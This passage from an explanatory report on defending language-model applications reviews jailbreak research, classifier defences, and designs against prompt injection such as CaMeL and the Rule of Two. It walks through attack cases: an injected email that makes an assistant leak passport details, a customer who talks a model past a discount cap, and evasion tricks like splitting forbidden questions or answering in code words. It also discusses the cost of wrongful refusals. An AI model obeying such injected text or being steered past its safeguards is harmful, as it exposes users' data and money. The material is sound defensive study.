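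They argued that larger models would not solve the problem. The objectives would still compete, and a larger model might acquire more abilities that safety training doesn't cover. Later researchers found further gaps of this kind. According to *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), safety training rarely included conversations of several turns, so an attacker could spread a request over a dialogue. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines techniques that a model's defences blocked individually and presents the results as evidence for mismatched generalisation.

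The two explanations may not be complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the causes of failure are still insufficiently understood. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) found that simple classifiers reading the internal activations of a small Llama model could distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones about as well as specialised safety models. This worked even on a version fine-tuned to remove its restrictions. They argue that harmful prompts already make refusal words more likely, but often not likely enough for the model to choose them. If so, some jailbreaks work even though the model has detected that the request is harmful, which fits competing objectives better than a failure to detect harm. Role confusion, described in the previous section, may explain other cases.

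### Training on the attacks that people find

The most direct fix is to collect successful jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. This changes the weights, so only the developer or someone else who has the weights can do it. Every application that uses the new version gets the improvement.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.915^{10}$). Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail every time and others may nearly always work, so this calculation only illustrates the effect of retrying.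 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers fixed jailbreak prompts and attacks over several turns in separate sections. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing the system card, reports that in early tests both models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after seeing this regression, and judges that the change partly mitigated the problem. Builders who upgrade to a newer model should therefore repeat their jailbreak tests.

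Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also reports how the model handled ordinary harmful requests in multi-turn conversations. The model did better than its predecessor on requests about biological weapons but worse on those about surveillance and influence operations, so a single overall refusal rate would hide these differences.

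Anthropic's finding about severity and OpenAI's refusal percentage can't be compared directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this scale to the scores that security teams give software flaws.

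Independent testers can compare models under the same conditions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol did well here even though it refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set. Two likely reasons are that the tests used different attacks and that FAR.AI tested each model's safeguards as a whole. OpenAI had strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, which can block answers the model itself would give.

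### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them. The company that runs the main model can retrain the classifier or change its threshold without altering the main model's weights, so the classifier is quicker to update than the main model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as buying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training used the list to generate example requests and answers. The researchers then translated the examples, reworded them and added known jailbreak techniques. They trained two classifiers on the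 results, one that reads the user's prompt and another that scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The participants worked on ten questions for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained such answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report had qualifying answers to more than five.

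Some of these partial successes were weaker than they looked. Many of the best reports relied on questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, or on answers so long that they happened to match the grading criteria. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Companies therefore also need to test the software around a classifier.

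The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automated attacks, including kinds they had left out of its training. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this later version with the low refusal rate.

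*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents Anthropic's successor to the older design. Further tests had shown two ways past that design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a longer text and have the model reassemble them, or could get the model to answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier without access to the prompt. Both methods can make the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

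The new system reads each answer together with its prompt, using what the researchers call an exchange classifier. Because this was expensive, they later put a cheap screen in front of it. In the final version, the screen is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores:

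$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table compares the versions. A "serious attack" here is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older system is the researchers' own version of the 2025 design, and its compute use is set to 100.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
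|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, cheap one first | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's 40-fold figure compares the final system with the exchange classifier. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The researchers also compare their refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look much larger than it was, because their own version of the older design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

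The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks. If such attacks turn up independently, the chance of finding no more than one is

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

A system no better than the old one could therefore have produced this result about one time in eight. The protected models also differed between tests, and the researchers changed the questions and payments. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic, so outside replication would be valuable.

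These classifiers also block only what their constitution covers. A constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons might not cover the conventional bomb in case A. The travel company would then depend on the model's own refusals, however good the classifiers' published results for nerve agents were.

### What wrongful refusals cost

A small refusal rate can affect many people. If a service receives one million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, it refuses

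$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 500$$

requests a day. If each conversation in the 2025 test counts as one request, an increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals a day. The prototype's 44% would mean 440,000. The 3,800 is itself uncertain, because 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19. A sample that small is compatible with roughly 2,000 to 5,500 extra refusals a day.

The 500 refusals may include some that stopped real attacks, because Cunningham and colleagues counted every refusal on real traffic. Suppose that 100 of the million requests were attacks and the system caught 95 of them. The other 405 refusals, about four in five, would have blocked people who had done nothing wrong. Because attacks are so rare, even an accurate classifier can mostly stop innocent people.

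Wrongful refusals also fall unevenly on users. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If all 405 fell on 10,000 legitimate chemistry requests, chemists would lose about 4% of their requests and other users would be unaffected.

Companies are making this trade-off with current models. Anthropic says it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help for GPT-6.2. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges this restricts some legitimate research into software flaws and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

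### Monitoring accounts and restricting capabilities

A classifier can judge one exchange at a time, but an attacker usually needs many attempts, so a provider can also monitor users for repeated failures. A user whom a classifier blocks fifty times in an evening stands out, even if the next attempt succeeds. OpenAI lists detecting threats offline and disrupting them among its defences. It has also improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, which should help when someone spreads a request across them. It treats accounts that it considers higher risk more conservatively.

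Monitoring lets the company that runs the accounts act against a user, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. A model provider can monitor its direct customers, but thousands of travellers may use the model through the travel company's single account. Only the travel company can then tell which traveller made the fifty attempts, unless it gives the provider an identifier for each traveller. Monitoring is also weak against someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website, because that person may succeed at the first attempt. Attackers who expect a ban can open new accounts.

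A provider can also limit what someone can get from a successful jailbreak by withholding a dangerous capability, or a whole model, from most users. Anthropic's researchers, for instance, use models without refusal training to generate test data, and anyone with access to one does not need a jailbreak. Providers can also offer sensitive help only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The provider normally sets these limits, though a government may intervene, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

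These limits matter more as models become more capable. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI test using recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A jailbreak that worked equally often on both models would therefore give an attacker more useful help from the newer one. But restricting access also affects defenders, who need to find the same flaws to fix them.

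### What an application builder can do

The travel company rents its model through an API, a connection that lets its software send text and receive answers. It can't retrain the model, read its activations or change the provider's classifiers. But it controls what reaches the model and what reaches the customer, so it can add its own filters.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that needs no access to the model's weights. One part turns a request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary and checks whether important information is missing. Requests that hide their purpose in an unusual structure tend to lose information in this process. Another part looks for harmful intent in the original wording. Using a Qwen model, the filter cut attack success from 29.3% to 10% on one set of jailbreaks and from 15.2% to 0.1% on a set that hides requests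 in code. It also blocked 2.2% of the harmless requests in a general benchmark. At that rate, it would wrongly refuse 22,000 of every million harmless requests, many more than Anthropic's system would, although the two systems' refusal rates come from different kinds of traffic.

A filter can also pass a warning to the main model. In *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a separate model analyses each request, then either blocks it or places a risk report before it. The report can help the main model recognise a harmful request framed as a story, but it is only more text in the context, so the main model still has to act on it.

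*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation at chosen points in a prompt to disrupt the patterns that many jailbreaks rely on. The researchers tested it on 33 models against 22 kinds of attack. On a scale where 10 means full compliance with a harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2, while the average quality of answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. Some attacks still got the highest scores. The researchers used fixed attacks and make no claim about attackers who know how the punctuation is inserted and revise their prompts to get around it. This is a serious limit because such adaptive attacks have done well against twelve other published defences, as discussed under testing below.

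The travel company may get more protection by limiting the assistant to travel. Deciding whether a request is about travel is often easier for a filter than deciding whether it is dangerous. A request for a story about a retired chemist would fail the travel test even if its purpose is well hidden. The company should enforce the limit with a separate filter as well as a line in the system prompt, because a customer might persuade the model to ignore the line. Customers would lose help with their children's homework, and an attacker could still disguise a request as a travel question.

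The company can also switch to another model. FAR.AI's results show that the choice can make a large difference, but they date from July 2026 and concern severe attacks with chemical, biological or cyber weapons. A builder worried about fraud or harassment needs tests on those subjects.

### Open weights and fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's classifiers, accounts or access limits. The safety training comes with the weights, but the person running the model can train it further until it stops refusing. If the developer later finds a jailbreak and releases a repaired version, it can't force anyone to replace the old copy.

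Removing a model's safety restrictions may not remove every refusal. Song and colleagues tested a Llama model that someone had fine-tuned to be as helpful as possible without safety limits. More than 45% of its responses to two sets of harmful requests were still refusals or only slightly helpful. These remaining refusals offer little protection against a determined user, who can retry or train the model further.

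Open weights also give an honest builder more options. Song and colleagues' defence estimates how risky a prompt is by reading 16 of the model's attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the text. It makes refusal words more likely as the estimate rises. In their tests, models without safety training could match or surpass safety-trained versions when given this defence. The travel company could run it on its own server, but a criminal with a copy of the same model could leave it out.

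Some providers let a builder fine-tune a hosted model on its own examples while the provider keeps the weights. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals because it changes the same weights that safety training adjusted. The provider can still screen the training data, monitor the account and run separate classifiers on the answers. Probes need more care because they read activations that fine-tuning may have changed. After fine-tuning, the builder should repeat the jailbreak tests rather than rely on the original model's results.

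### Why these defences miss case C

Training on jailbreaks wouldn't have prevented case C, in which a line in a hotel's email got the assistant to send out passport details. A request to send an email with an attachment isn't forbidden, and a hotel may have a good reason to ask for passport details before guests arrive.

A weapons classifier would have found nothing to block. *DoubtProbe* would have examined the clerk's harmless request for a summary, and Yin and colleagues explicitly exclude injections through documents and tools from its scope. Account monitoring would have shown an honest clerk doing her job, since the attacker never needed an account. The company couldn't have withheld email as a dangerous capability without giving up much of what it uses the assistant for.

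The company could train a classifier to block every message that contains passport details. That would stop the theft, but it would also stop staff from sending the same details to a hotel that needed them. An email requested by a stranger could match one requested by a member of staff word for word, so no filter that reads only the email could tell them apart.

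## Limiting what prompt injection can do in an application

In case C, the travel assistant obeyed a line in a hotel's email and sent out customers' passport details. The company can't make the model ignore every such line, but it can build the application so that obeying one does little harm. For example, it can keep passport details away from the part of the assistant that reads email.

### Why builders should expect some injections to work

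The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends designing on that assumption. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, because a model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. In his view, detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking which text is data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make.

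He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

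OpenAI says much the same about its ChatGPT Atlas browser, in which an agent clicks and types for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it sells the agent. It still expects better training and safeguards to make attacks harder and more expensive.

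These expert judgements don't prove that no future model could separate instructions from data, and they concern the model more than the application around it. If a model has no tools and its answer goes only to a reader, instructions injected through a web page can't make it issue a refund. A builder can therefore rule out particular harms without knowing how to stop the model from following injected instructions.

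### Listing inputs, actions and worst results

The travel company should first list everything the assistant reads and who can write to it. Strangers can write to some internal sources. The booking system belongs to the company, for example, but customers fill in its special-requests field.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | Any customer |
| Company email | Anyone who knows the address |
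| Web pages | The site's owner, people who post there, and anyone who breaks in |
| Booking records | Staff, and customers through the special-requests field |

The company should then list every action and its worst result. According to David C, the worst result is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tool.

| What the assistant can do | Worst result |
|---|---|
| Look up bookings | Passport details enter the context, where another action can send them out |
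| Send email | Strangers receive customer records, or customers receive fraud in the company's name |
| Open a web page | Customer records leave as part of the page's address |
| Issue refunds and discount codes | The attacker takes money or free holidays |
| Answer the person using it | The person acts on false payment details or follows a dangerous link |

With both lists, the company can look for combinations to remove. The customer chat doesn't need to read company email, and the staff's email assistant doesn't need to issue discount codes. Splitting the assistant in two takes little work and stops a stranger's email from triggering a discount.

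David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Someone who emails the travel company can't look up bookings, so the model shouldn't be able to while it works on that email. This would have stopped the theft in case C. But it would also prevent some useful work, because a clerk may want the assistant to answer a hotel's honest question about tonight's guests, which requires both the email and the bookings.

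### The three conditions for data theft and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison, writing as simonw (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. The assistant in case C met all three. Removing any one would have stopped the theft, even if the model had still obeyed the hotel's email.

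A single tool can combine untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which anyone can write, and private code repositories. It could also send private material out in pull requests, which are proposed code changes. According to Willison's newsletter, vendors fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had collected, usually by blocking the route out. Vendors can't do that for users who combine tools from different sources.

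The three conditions cover only theft of data, but an injected instruction to refund a stranger's ticket can work without access to private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers such actions. It advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, the agent should be subject to human supervision or some other reliable check.

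Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical travel assistant much like this one. The assistant searches the web and has customers' private details, so Meta limits what it can do. A person confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it builds itself. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal records. Injected text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the records out.

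Meta's original diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that under the rule every system that matters is sensitive, whether or not it holds secrets. An agent without sensitive access could therefore act only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but builders must then judge sensitivity by what could go wrong, so the travel company's refund tool is sensitive even if it shows the assistant no customer data.

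An attack can still work against an agent with only two of the properties if a person completes it. Suppose the email assistant can read messages and company records but can't send or change anything. An injected line could make it tell the clerk that the hotel has a new bank account, and the clerk might then pay the thief. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers less consequential, but a false account number could cost the company as much as an unauthorised refund.

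A builder may also wrongly believe that a property is absent. Meta suggests, for example, letting an email agent read messages only from trustworthy senders. The hotel in case C was a regular supplier, so its messages would probably have passed that filter even if someone had broken into its mailbox.

### Keeping the email away from the model that has the tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model has tools and sees only trusted input, mainly the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. With this design, case C would go as follows:

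1. The controller passes the clerk's request for a summary to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the morning's email. The controller fetches the messages, stores them as `VAR1`, and tells the privileged model only that `VAR1` is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the messages to the quarantined model, which reads the hotel's line about passports. If it obeys, all it can do is write something.
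5. The controller stores the result as `VAR2`. The privileged model, which still hasn't seen any of this text, asks the controller to show `VAR2` to the clerk.

The passport details aren't leaked because the quarantined model, which read the line, can't look them up or send email, and the privileged model never received the line. This works only if free text from the quarantined model never reaches the privileged one. The controller may pass on an answer that it can check against a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and fails if a programmer lets untrusted text through by mistake.

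It also has a flaw that he didn't notice at the time. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to send the hotel tonight's guest list, using the address in this morning's email. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Injected text in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the list there without receiving any injected instruction.

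### How CaMeL checks where data came from

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw and designed a system to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the guest list, the program might look like this:

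```
email   = get_email(sender="hotel", date="today")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for guest lists", email)
guests  = get_guest_list(hotel="hotel", date="today")
send_email(recipient=address, body=guests)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Here, `email` came from outside the company. The interpreter tracks that `address` was derived from `email`, so it treats `address` as untrusted too. The tag on `guests` might allow the list to be shared with staff and the hotel's registered address.

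Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies that the builder has written as ordinary code. A policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. If the injected text had supplied a stranger's address, the check would fail, and the system would either refuse to send the list or ask the clerk for approval. The check doesn't depend on how convincing the email was, because no model is involved in it.

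In the original case C, CaMeL would stop the theft earlier. The clerk asked only for a summary, so the program would fetch the messages, summarise them and display the result. It would contain no command to look up passports or send email, and the hotel's email couldn't add one. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of an existing program runs. For example, if the clerk had asked the assistant to send the guest list only to hotels that requested it, a fake request could trigger the sending step, but the policy would still check the recipient.

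### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office accounts, and plants instructions in what they read. CaMeL's designers claim that it "effectively solves" this benchmark, in a passage that Willison quotes. Other researchers have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the rival system. Under attack, CaMeL completed the task in 195 of the 629 cases and the rival system in 356. These figures may understate what a well-tuned version of CaMeL could do, because the researchers had to adapt it to their test set-up and had an interest in their own system doing better.

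Nikolaou and colleagues got a better result. They had built an extension to CaMeL, so they had less reason to make it look bad. In their test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Another 22 failed with and without the extension because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In 17 more, both versions blocked the plan for breaking a security policy even though there was no attack. A product could ask the user for approval in these cases instead of refusing, which would leave fewer tasks unfinished but interrupt the user more often.

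Zero successes in 629 attempts would be good evidence that the design resists the kinds of attack tested. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.5% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The design itself is a better reason for confidence, because it stops an injected instruction from adding a tool call even if the attacker uses wording that the benchmark didn't include.

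Some of CaMeL's limitations come from requests that are hard to plan in advance. If a clerk asks the assistant to deal with whatever the hotel wants, the privileged model can't write a complete program without knowing what the hotel's email contains. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on agents succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the content. The requests that suit CaMeL least may therefore also be the most dangerous to give an ordinary agent. OpenAI advises Atlas users to give the agent specific tasks rather than tell it to review their email and do whatever is needed.

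### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL can't ensure that a summary is true. In case C, the hotel's email could make the quarantined model leave out a cancellation or report a false bank account, and the clerk would read the result as the assistant's own summary of the morning. The interpreter records that the summary came from untrusted text, so the application could label it that way and link each claim to the original message, but the clerk would still have to check the claims.

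The same gap matters in case D. A model has to read the ferry page to answer the customer, and the hidden chemist story could make it write bomb-making instructions. The application would then show the answer to the customer as planned, without any unusual tool call. Only the model's own refusal or an output filter would stop the customer from seeing the instructions.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption holds for the clerk in case C but not for the customer in case B, who typed the false claim about head office himself. The planner would treat his message as a legitimate request. A policy that blocks any discount above 10% would still protect the company, but only if someone had thought to write it. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining such policies is a burden.

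The policies normally look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it runs. In their notation, a rule that the assistant must check a booking before any refund could be

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{refund} \Rightarrow \text{booking checked})$$

**A** means on every path through the program and **G** means at every point, so the formula says that no path can reach a refund without an earlier check. When a plan breaks such a rule, the software gives the planner an example of the violation, and the planner tries again. The researchers tested seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's agent. Their system caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what kinds of unsafe plans the addition can catch, not how often such plans occur.

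In applications with several agents, one agent can also mistake injected text passed on by another for its user's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. Each ran CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the summary, but it pasted the text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it followed the hidden instruction and sent the email.

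A builder who applied Meta's rule to each agent separately could also miss this attack. The database agent read untrusted and private data but couldn't send anything, while the messaging agent could send messages but had no access to the database. Together they had all three properties, so the builder has to apply the rule to the whole system.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The weakness seems to have rarely mattered for the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller with more capable models.

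### Smaller permissions and fewer ways out

Most builders can get some of the benefit without writing an interpreter by following the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. The travel company could give the customer chat a lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's booking, and a refund tool that pays only to the original card. The lookup tool should get the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, because the model could supply another customer's number.

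This also fixes much of case B. The discount cap was a sentence in the system prompt, and the customer persuaded the model to ignore it. If the discount system itself rejects anything above 10%, the cap holds whatever the customer tells the model about head office. David C recommends using ordinary software to constrain actions in this way, rather than relying on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

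OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid login may let an agent into a system without settling which actions someone has authorised it to take. Security teams also need to know on whose behalf the agent is acting. If the email assistant logs in as "Travel Desk", the booking system can't distinguish a lookup made for a clerk from one made in response to a hotel's hidden request.

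For some jobs, an application can strictly limit what passes from untrusted text to the rest of the system. Willison's newsletter describes six such designs from a group of researchers at companies and universities. If a clerk wants to forward this month's invoices to the accounts department, a separate model can read each email and answer only yes or no. A malicious email could still be forwarded by mistake, but it couldn't change the recipient. In another design, the software turns a customer's message into a database query and then removes the message from the context. The model that writes the offer receives only the search results, not any claim the customer made about head office.

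Restricting outgoing connections limits the damage if private data reaches a model that has read untrusted text. A web address can carry data, for example as a long string after a question mark, and the site's owner receives that string when anyone opens the address. Displaying an image can send data the same way, because the user's browser requests the image automatically. Willison therefore recommended that assistants call only vetted services, and show links and images only from an approved list of addresses. The approved sites must not leak data either, for instance through logs that others can read.

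The travel assistant needs to open ferry companies' websites, so a short list of approved sites may not be practical. It could instead fetch pages through a search service, with no customer data in the request, and open only addresses the service returned. Email is harder to restrict because its purpose is to send text to outsiders. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can put stolen data in a plausible message if the company's network permits any email. The company therefore needs to check what data the message contains and who may read that data, as CaMeL does.

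Failed attempts are also worth recording. An attacker usually has to refine an injection before it works, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. If the email assistant suddenly tries to look up passports and the booking system refuses, the company has lost nothing, but it should find out which message the assistant had just read.

### When a person has to approve

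The remaining actions may need human approval. In case C, the application could have shown the clerk the outgoing message and asked her to confirm it. She had asked for a summary, so an email full of passport details would probably have alarmed her.

A user who approves messages all day is less likely to notice an attack. Suppose she confirms 100 a day and one in 20,000 is an attack. She would see an attack about once every 200 working days, and on the other days, clicking "OK" without reading would do no harm. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to approve everything as fast as possible. Meta lists blind confirmation as one way a design that follows Meta's rule can still fail, and the CaMeL paper also warns about user fatigue. Even experts make such mistakes, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did in 2025 when he fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

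Researchers have reported that automatic approval in some coding agents let injected text run commands that nobody had checked. Software can safely approve some actions, such as sending a booking confirmation to the customer's registered address, if the rules are fixed and the worst result is minor. Letting a model estimate the risk of each action is less reliable because an attacker can try to influence the estimate.

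The company should therefore ask for approval only when an action is both unusual and serious. The confirmation screen should show the recipient and attachments directly from the tool call and list the outside text the assistant has read. If the model writes the explanation, an injection can make a theft look like routine paperwork. The person approving must also know enough to tell when to refuse. A clerk can recognise that a hotel doesn't need every customer's passport, but a customer can't judge whether the assistant is about to open a dangerous web address.

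### What the model's developer can contribute

The model's developer can make it less likely that an application will need these protections. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues trained models to prioritize messages from more privileged sources, so that a system prompt would outrank a web page, an approach that became known as the instruction hierarchy. Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, focus on separating instructions from data. StruQ puts them in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to ignore commands in the data part. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

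StruQ and SecAlign were much better at stopping familiar attacks than attacks designed to beat them. In a 2025 study of twelve defences, discussed under testing below, fixed attacks succeeded 62% of the time against StruQ and 5% against SecAlign, according to the results Willison reproduces. When automated attackers could keep revising their text, the rates rose to 100% for StruQ and 96% for SecAlign. A builder who had tested SecAlign only with a fixed list of attacks would have found the 5% rate reassuring.

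Developers have since automated the search for new attacks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train a model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. In one demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, and had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025.

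This kind of training probably helps. By June 2026, leading closed models could mostly resist the fake-reasoning attack. The training also protects applications whose builders have taken no precautions, which system designs like CaMeL can't do. But the travel company can't see what the training covered or repair a gap in it, so it should still assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text.

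### Which designs products use

Atlas combines training with limits on what the agent can access. In its logged-out mode, the agent browses without access to the user's accounts, so a malicious page can't use them. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't need a login. It also says the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email. These measures follow the same reasoning as the Rule of Two, since they remove sensitive access or require a person's approval.

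At launch in October 2025, Atlas also had a "Watch Mode" that was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked at another tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, and the agent carried on when he switched to another application. His informal test is now a year old and the product may have changed, but the result shows why buyers should try such controls themselves.

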